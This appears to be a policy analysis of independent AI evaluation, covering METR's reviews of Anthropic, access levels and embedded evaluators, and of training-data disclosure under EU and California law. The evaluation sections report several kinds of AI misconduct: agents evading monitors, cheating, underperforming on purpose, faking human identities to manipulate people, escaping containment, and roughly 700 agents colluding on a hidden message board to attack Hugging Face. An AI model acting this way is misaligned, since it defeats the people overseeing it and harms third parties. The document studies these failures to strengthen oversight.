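The case for requiring outside testers depends partly on what they find. In 2025 and 2026, outside testers discovered problems that companies had missed and revealed others that companies knew about and had played down. Most of the published detail comes from METR's work with Anthropic, though, and a company that invites outsiders in may have less to hide than one that does not.

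### Anthropic's August risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report acknowledging that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of 2. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

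METR read a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version than in the public one. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

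METR's review therefore revealed something that Anthropic knew but had not said. The public sentence matched the company's central estimate. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty, and readers did not learn that the company might already have passed its own warning line.

METR also made its own estimate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Using the benchmark scores alone, the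 team got 1.9, but other ways of analysing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9.

People outside the company disagreed about how much this added. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, called it the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 six weeks earlier. Even so, a company's claim is more credible once an outsider has checked it against internal data. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met the threshold.

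This is good evidence for outside scrutiny, but it does not quite support the duty in the code. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Appendix 3.5 covers only model evaluations, so a signatory could comply fully without anyone doing what METR did.

### Other findings

METR had already found problems in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but later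 evidence, including METR's own tests, persuaded it.

A METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors "with modest effort", according to METR's June progress report (METR, 2026). The monitors did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have revealed the plan almost immediately, so METR thought current models would find it very hard to do the same. Testing a model through an API could not have found these weaknesses.

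In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found during a cybersecurity evaluation that AI agents had created fake human identities and used them to try to manipulate people (Moody, 2026). Moody counts this among three major incidents in which agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them, so the evaluation revealed the danger partly by letting it happen. More outside testing would create more opportunities for such escapes unless the testers contain the agents well.

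Outsiders can also correct a company's account of an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the truth was much worse than the first announcements had implied. They campaign against advanced AI, but METR's numbers support this claim. Because the investigation came after the damage, it supports giving investigators quick access more than it supports testing before release.

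Outside reviewers sometimes add little. In March 2026 METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented" and suggested more analysis in some places. Its main judgement revealed no serious flaw, though it gave some reassurance to readers who distrust Anthropic.

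Companies also disclose serious failures themselves. Anthropic revealed in its August report that filters meant to stop its models helping with biological weapons had not covered some of its traffic for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* called this the most serious thing in the document. An outsider testing the public version of a model would probably have found the filters working. Finding the gap required knowing which conversations bypassed them.

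### What each level of access can show

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access and match each to one of the standards the code uses to define "appropriate" measures.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be enough | Standard in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | They query the model and read its outputs, sometimes with its chains of thought. They receive minimal information about it. | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | Best practice |
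| AL2, "grey-box" | They also see some of the model's internals, such as activations or the probabilities behind its words, and receive substantial information. | A significant jump in capability | State of the art |
| AL3, "white-box" | They see all the internals, can train the model further, and receive comprehensive information. | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative processes |

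A black-box test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but it cannot easily prove that the model can't. Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack once in every 100 attempts on average. A tester limited to 50 attempts has about a 61% chance (0.99^50) of seeing no success. With 500 attempts, that chance falls below 1%. A low request limit can therefore hide a real danger from a competent tester. Seeing the probabilities the model assigned to possible words can help, because they show how close it came to an answer it did not give.

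Giving a model more attempts does not help if it refuses or deliberately does worse than it can. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it made two checks that needed more than the model's final answers. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning, which revealed many cases of cheating, and judged that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. It also had OpenAI answer a checklist. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

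Reading a model's reasoning may become less useful. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), OpenAI reported that monitoring the reasoning of its newer GPT-6 Astra had become harder and less reliable. This strengthens the case for giving evaluators access to a model's internals, which Charnock and colleagues say allows more effective red teaming than queries alone. Deeper access and more time can also benefit companies, because evaluators can rerun a doubtful test and avoid reporting a danger that isn't there.

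Evaluators often get much less than the 20 business days that the code gives as an example. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of API access with visible reasoning. It ran only a few tests of its own and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. An outsider working this way can notice inconsistencies in the company's figures but will struggle to find a problem that the company never measured.

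If Charnock and colleagues are right that grey-box access is the state of the art, Article 55's reference to the state of the art may already require more than an API that returns only text. But that classification is the researchers' own. They also found that companies often restrict evaluators to black-box access, and companies could cite this finding as evidence that deeper access is not yet normal.

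### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluation is meant to remove these limits by giving evaluators employee-like access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given such access to six METR staff, whom it compared to the examiners that regulators station in banks. It gave other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's agreements with its four assessors followed in mid-November.

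Anthropic had more control under its older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed another part of the August report for METR, was based on the internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

| Work | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Company information and ten business days by API | Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version |
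| METR's review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's assessment of research speed, November 2026 | Internal data and interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
| Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
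| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November 2026 | An agreed scope for each | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Even without the veto, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

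Deeper access can therefore produce conclusions that are better founded but harder to verify. METR could state in its earlier, shallower study of four companies that nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Verification is less of a problem for a regulator than for the public, because the AI Office can demand confidential evidence that it needs for its work.

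The Office's workshop in January 2027 will cover many of these questions. In its call for participants, the European Commission asks whether embedded evaluators should see training data, logs, incident records and models that a company uses only internally, and whether they should be told about new training methods in advance. It also asks how to settle disputes if evaluators want to widen their assessment.

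Other questions are on what grounds a provider may redact a report or delay its publication, how long a delay may last, and whether the evaluator should disclose if missing material affects the report's conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic already allowed METR to disclose this. The code's limit of 30 business days on delays was written for evaluators who receive access after release, so it may not help those who work inside a company before release.

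### Hungary's proposal

Martino Lena reported on 2 November that Hungary had proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. A month later, Hungary's science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, arrived at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels and called on the EU to act together and initiate an international agreement on the safe development and use of AI (Ancsy, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

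One clear advantage of public teams would be that a company could not choose a more agreeable evaluator or end the arrangement after a critical report. The Commission can already obtain employee-level access when it evaluates a model, but this does not give it a permanent presence. A standing team would probably need either the company's consent or new legislation.

Staffing would also be difficult. Placing six people at each of 15 providers would require 90 people, nearly as many as the 100 that the code's chairs wanted for the AI Office's entire safety unit. A smaller team could visit several companies in turn, but it would lose some of the familiarity with internal systems that makes embedding useful.

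### Dependence, leaks and false assurance

Outside evaluators usually depend on the company for access, even if they take no money from it. According to Martino Lena, Anthropic did not give the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, although METR was able to test it. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that either decision could have been made in good faith, but objects that so much depends on the company's goodwill. The code reduces this problem by normally requiring signatories to have a qualified evaluator for each risk, but they can still choose which one.

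An evaluator might also soften its findings to get invited back. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and still received far deeper access in August, which gives some reason to doubt this. But another company might respond differently, and the public might not hear about it.

Readers of evaluation reports often cannot judge the evaluators' independence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders, and scored how fully each reported various details on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the company had chosen and paid them, on which 17 of the reports gave no information. The scores measure reporting, not the quality of the tests, and all the reports predate the final code.

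Companies' worries about security have some basis. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators could work out details of a model's architecture from the probabilities it returns. Those who study its safety filters might learn to get around them, and a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. People who test for several companies might also unintentionally pass knowledge between them.

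Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with temporary accounts, staff screening, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms for documents. They also note that some grey-box and white-box methods can work through an API without giving evaluators the model's parameters. This partly answers the providers who wanted to limit outsiders to an API, since an API can still allow deeper testing. But the safeguards take staff time, and some privacy-preserving tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

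False assurance is harder to prevent, because a reassuring result from a shallow test looks much like one from a thorough test. Even a thorough test depends on choices that are not purely technical. Martino Lena gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, refuses 50 and fails 20. OpenAI's method gives a score of 80%, while counting refusals as failures gives 30%. OpenAI's choice is the cautious one, but a company that counted refusals as failures could present the same model as much safer.

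Martino Lena objects that outside testers "still grade against standards set by providers". If she is right, they do not solve this problem. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points where such judgements arise, so that providers have to explain their choices and officials can compare them. The list would make weak tests easier to recognise, though it would not improve them.

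## Whether training data can be disclosed without giving away trade secrets

Companies give two separate reasons for not disclosing training data. The first is that nobody can feasibly document so much of it, which Meta calls "technically impracticable at scale". The second is that disclosure could reveal to rivals what Meta calls its "secret recipes". Either objection could hold without the other, but they are slightly at odds, because a company that doesn't know what is in its data will find it harder to show that the contents are a valuable secret.

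### What makes trillions of words hard to document

A company that can store its training text can easily store a list of the documents in it, so volume is a smaller obstacle to disclosure than it may seem. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, in documents of 1,000 tokens each, would contain 15 billion documents. A 200-byte record for each document has room for a web address, a date and a digital fingerprint of the text. All the records together would take up 3 terabytes, which fits on one hard disk, while the text itself would take up 60 terabytes at about four bytes a token.

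Finding out who owns each document is much harder. It would take a person about 475 years to spend one second on each of the 15 billion documents. Software can do much of this work, but not all of it.

Duplicate text is one reason a list of domains can misidentify the sources of training data. The same news story may appear on 300 websites, and developers normally delete all copies but one, partly because models tend to memorise text they see repeatedly. If the remaining copy comes from a site that copied the story from a newspaper, the list will include that site and omit the newspaper.

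Records of where data came from also get lost, because many datasets build on older ones whose compilers kept the text but discarded the web addresses. For models released before 2 August 2025, the European Commission lets providers leave gaps in the summary if they cannot find some of the information despite their best efforts, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. They must state and justify those gaps. Developers collecting new data can keep the addresses, so this problem should shrink over time.

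Licences are often mixed. One web page may contain a journalist's article, an agency's photograph and readers' comments, each with a different owner. An open licence on a dataset may cover only the compiler's work in assembling it, not the texts inside.

Personal data makes it risky to publish a dataset, but not to describe one. Anyone who downloads the dataset gets the names and addresses in it, and if someone later asks for their data to be deleted, the publisher can't delete it from those copies. A list of domains contains little personal data, apart from domains named after their owners.

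Synthetic data has no single outside author to list. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated training data for Astra. Each of those models had its own training data, so a full account of Astra's sources would have to include theirs, and nobody could usefully trace a synthetic sentence back to particular books.

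A provider that kept records can therefore list its sources, and probably its documents. A complete list of works and their owners is not yet feasible, which is a problem for the itemised list that the Parliament wants. This is a poor objection to the Commission's template, which does not require providers to list works or owners.

### Models that come with their training data

Some developers publish the data itself. In November 2025, the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released OLMo 3 along with Dolma 3, a pool of about 9 trillion tokens, and the roughly 6 trillion tokens it selected from that pool to train the model. It also published the proportions of the mixture and the filtering code. Anyone can check which documents were used and repeat the selection.

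The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL released the language model Apertus in September 2025 with Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, relying on public datasets, and published the code for rebuilding the training data from them. They also removed pages from older crawls if the site had since opted out of AI crawling.

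Apertus and GPT-6 Astra fall in the same range on the template for amount of text, "more than 10 trillion" tokens. That range has no upper limit, so Astra may have used several times as much text as Apertus. The gap in computation is clearer. A common estimate of computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, this gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under the Act's threshold for systemic risk. The largest OLMo 3 model, with 32 billion parameters, comes to about 1.2 × 10^24.

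OpenAI trained Astra on text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Its sources include material from commercial partners, conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, and work it commissioned from professionals. OpenAI probably could not publish the partners' material without breaking its contracts, and it could not justify publishing users' conversations.

The open models OLMo and Apertus are strong evidence that a developer can document trillions of tokens when it builds from public sources and plans for disclosure from the start, though they are weaker evidence that a commercial developer could publish everything it uses. But the template requires only a description of the data, which is much closer to what the developers of OLMo and Apertus have already shown to be possible.

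### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 protects information that meets three conditions. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the company must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A collection of public facts can qualify if outsiders do not know the "precise configuration and assembly of its components".

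A list of crawled domains only partly meets these conditions. Rivals can guess many of the largest sites, and every site owner can look for the crawler in the visitor logs. Companies that host or protect many websites can see far more of the sites it visits. The complete list, in order of size, is still not public, and a rival might learn from it that some obscure site has unusually good material. The template partly protects such finds, because a small but excellent source will usually fall outside the top 10% of domains. But it would expose a large source that competitors had overlooked, and the company that found it could reasonably object.

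A data mixture is a much better candidate for a trade secret. Suppose a developer trains 200 small models and finds that 22% computer code works better than 15%. Outsiders cannot see that figure in the finished model, it was expensive to find, and a competitor could use it immediately. Other developers' published mixtures don't reveal it either. However, neither the template nor the final code of practice requires companies to disclose the mixture, so they can comply without revealing their best secret.

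Whether describing data filtering would give away trade secrets depends on the level of detail. Every competent developer knows about removing duplicates and scoring pages for quality, so a general description of these methods reveals no secret. OpenAI's entry on illegal content, for example, reveals little by mentioning keyword rules, hash-matching (comparing files with fingerprints of known material) and classifiers. The exact classifier, the examples used to train it and the score at which it rejects a page could all be trade secrets.

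A company cannot refuse to disclose information merely because it qualifies as a trade secret. The directive does not override EU or national laws that require disclosure in the public interest, even of trade secrets. But the AI Act directs the AI Office to take account of trade secrets in the template, so the legal argument is about whether the required disclosure is proportionate. In its notice on the template, the European Commission says it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights meaningfully.

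The Commission also expects disclosure to bring some benefit to competition, for example by letting customers learn whether one model was trained on another's output. Companies that object because they fear helping their rivals are partly objecting to an effect the Commission wants.

A list of sources may be valuable to keep secret because rivals would copy it, or because the owners of those sources would sue. The directive's wording could cover both reasons, but it also protects people who reveal a secret to expose illegal activity in the public interest. A court would probably be much more sympathetic to a company hiding its experiments than to one hiding a pirated library.

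### California's law and xAI's challenge

A company has already tried the trade-secret argument in an American court. California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. It covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones, with no exemption for small companies or open-weight models. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, counts 12 required topics, which include:

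- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed for datasets that keep changing;
- whether the data includes copyrighted, licensed or personal material;
- how the developer processed the data, and when it collected it;
- whether it used synthetic data.

Like the EU template, the law does not require a list of individual works. It also sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law.

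xAI sued at the end of 2025. In xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), its lawyers argue that developers spend heavily to find good data, "particularly from sources their competitors are not using". A model with unusual training can respond in unusual ways, and rivals who learned of the sources could imitate it. Consumers, on this account, care how a model performs and would gain little from the details. xAI's legal claims are that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague to follow.

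On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which American courts protect less strongly than other speech. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

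The ruling left open whether xAI had trade secrets. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that the judge wrote that the company had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", but a preliminary injunction requires success to be likely, not just possible. xAI might reply that it could not describe a secret in detail without giving it away, but this is only partly convincing because courts can receive such evidence under seal.

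xAI appealed, and the federal appeals court for the region, the Ninth Circuit, heard the case on 18 November 2026. California maintained that the company still hadn't identified a specific secret that it would have to publish. xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end, which is a fair question about a law with 12 open-ended topics. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The duty remains in force, and Judge Bernal has paused the rest of the case.

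The ruling has no authority in the EU, where the legal questions are different. But a European court would also want to know which fact, if published, would help which competitor. Meta's papers on the template are no more specific on this than xAI's motion was.

Companies' disclosures in California also make the risk to trade secrets look smaller. Popular AI found that xAI and OpenAI named only broad groups of sources, such as public internet data, third-party material and user information, all of which a rival would have guessed. xAI has revealed very little so far, though it can reasonably worry that the state will demand more later.

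### What providers have published in the EU

In the first months after the EU duty began in August 2025, the largest providers published nothing that followed the template. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss developers of Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. They also scored a similar document that Microsoft had not labelled as a summary under the Act.

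Many more summaries appeared around 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine began. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, although the model had been on sale since December 2025 and a summary is due on release. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries on 7 August. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 by early December. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese developer that had published one, but DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent have since done so. The threat of fines and the AI Office's first requests for information probably contributed a good deal to this increase.

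The tracker also lists 46 models that seem to need a summary but for which the researchers found none, including Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The list is preliminary, and some of these models may be versions of models that already have a summary. For example, OpenAI applies its disclosures for GPT-6 Astra to all later releases in that model's lifecycle.

OpenAI published its summary for Astra on time, one day before it released the model. The summary is seven pages long and has an answer in almost every field, but it reveals little about sources. It names only one dataset, Common Crawl, and does not specify which of the archive's many dated versions OpenAI used. When asked whether it had licensed data from rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "other" rather than "yes" or "no" and described "broad partnerships".

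In the template's field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists categories such as "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". The Commission's phrase "summarised narrative form" would be a weak defence of this, because the field is explicitly for domain names.

OpenAI also gives March 2013 to May 2026 as the period of crawling, but it was founded in 2015 and has said in California that it began collecting data around 2018. The earliest pages presumably came from someone else's crawl, but readers cannot tell whose.

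OpenAI is not unusual in this. In August the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Mistral had not even named its crawler, and website owners need that name to block it. Google had published one document for whole families of models, while Anthropic and Mistral had published a separate one for each model. Some providers also used noncommittal language, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

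The smaller developers' summaries are better but still have flaws. Hugging Face left out a field on synthetic data, and SpeakLeash sent readers to separate papers for details of its public datasets. In its document for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about data by stating that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues contacted the four developers that had proper summaries, but only the Apertus team had replied by the time the paper was written.

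The researchers score each summary on up to 242 criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each and more weight to the important ones. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether readers can find and understand it. The percentages below are from AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*, with transparency first and usefulness second.

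| Model | Public datasets | Crawled data | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus (first version) | 100 / 100 | 100 / not applicable | 90 / 97 |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | 69 / 100 | 65 / 100 | 75 / 73 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 46 / 7 | 73 / 24 | 66 / 47 |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | 6 / 0 | 61 / 39 | 60 / 53 |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | 41 / 44 | 69 / 24 | 58 / 49 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 7 / 0 | 62 / 39 | 57 / 51 |
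| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 47 / 44 | 40 / 39 | 54 / 58 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 32 / 44 | 55 / 24 | 53 / 48 |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | 54 / 44 | 0 / 0 | 43 / 41 |

The researchers count optional fields as if they were mandatory, to reward providers that volunteer more. A summary could therefore meet every legal requirement and still lose points, so these scores don't measure compliance. In the original study, one person scored each summary and a second checked the result, which is less reliable than having two people score it independently. The averages can also overstate a provider's openness. OpenAI got 73% for transparency on crawled data, though it named no domains.

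Some high scores also reflect how little a developer had to disclose. Bria's summary for Bria 3.2 scored 95% for usefulness, but Bria trains only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little information. The usefulness score for crawled data doesn't apply to the first version of Apertus. NVIDIA is a better comparison for the large providers because it is a very large company that reported crawled data and still scored 100% for usefulness in that category. However, it mainly sells chips, so it would lose less than they would if others copied its models.

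Meta, which refused to sign the code but is still bound by the template, scored about as well as Anthropic and Mistral, which signed.

Companies are similarly reticent in a broader comparison, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores them out of 100 on what they disclose about building and using their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because of new and harder questions, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. IBM scored 95, but the Dublin researchers could find no EU summary for its Granite 4.0, 4.1 or 4.2 models, so general openness does not guarantee that a company will publish the summary the Act requires.

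The index's history also suggests that some of the secrecy is habit. Its researchers asked companies to submit reports for the 2024 edition, and the 14 that did included information they had never published. Companies would be unlikely to give a voluntary ranking information that was vital to their competitive position.

### Who would learn what

Rightsholders want to know whether particular works were used in training, while companies mainly worry about competitors learning what data they used. These aims conflict less than they appear to in the debate over public lists, because companies can give information to rightsholders without giving it to competitors.

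| Route | Competitors learn | A rightsholder learns | The AI Office learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary, completed as the template requires | The main sources and the largest domains | The same | The same |
| Confidential disclosure to the AI Office | Nothing | Nothing directly | Whatever it can justify requesting |
| Search tool for rightsholders | Nothing, if access is well controlled | Whether her own work or website is in the data | Nothing, unless it operates the tool |
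| Inspection by an auditor | The published conclusions | The published conclusions | The auditor's full report, if the law provides for it |
| Publication of all the data | Everything | Everything | Everything |

Confidential disclosure to the AI Office gives secrets the most protection, and it already exists in part. It would let the Office check whether a public summary is true, which outsiders cannot do. Officials could request the full list of domains and see whether the tenth that was published really contained the largest ones. But the Office does not check individual works, so a novelist gains nothing unless the Office finds a wider problem and acts on it.

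A search tool would help her far more. She would enter a web address or part of a book, and the provider's server would compare it with an index of the training data. Searching for a whole novel would fail if the copy differed by one comma, so the tool would need to compare many short passages. A handful of matches might come from quotations in reviews, but thousands would mean that the training data included the book. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace already searches several trillion tokens within seconds to find passages that match a model's output.

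A competitor could use such a tool to reconstruct much of the secret list. At 200 questions a second, a script could test two million domains in under three hours. A limit of 100 questions a day would stretch the same search to about 55 years, though a determined rival could open many accounts. A better safeguard would be to make users prove that they control a site, for example by placing a file on it, before telling them whether it was in the data. Authorship of a book is harder to prove, but authors' societies could probably vouch for their members.

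The Commission recommends that providers answer requests about particular sites, which is a voluntary version of the same idea. This relies on the provider's honesty, and a company expecting a lawsuit has a reason to answer vaguely. A trusted intermediary, such as the one Parliament proposed, could run the search instead, but it would need a copy of the index and strong security.

Controlled inspection is the usual way to disclose data when neither side trusts the other. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a California copyright case brought by authors, a September 2024 court order let the authors' side examine OpenAI's training data at the company's premises, on a secured computer with no internet connection. xAI cites that order to support its claim that datasets are trade secrets, but the order is an equally good example of how a company can let opponents examine a dataset without revealing it to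 rivals.

An auditor could work in much the same way without a lawsuit, but would have to rely on samples. Suppose the auditor checks 3,000 domains, chosen at random from two million, and finds none that had opted out. If one domain in 1,000 had opted out, the chance of missing them all would be about 5% (0.999^3000), so the auditor could say with 95% confidence that the true share is below 0.1%. The full set could still include nearly 2,000 websites whose owners had refused, and the audit would not tell those owners that their sites were included.
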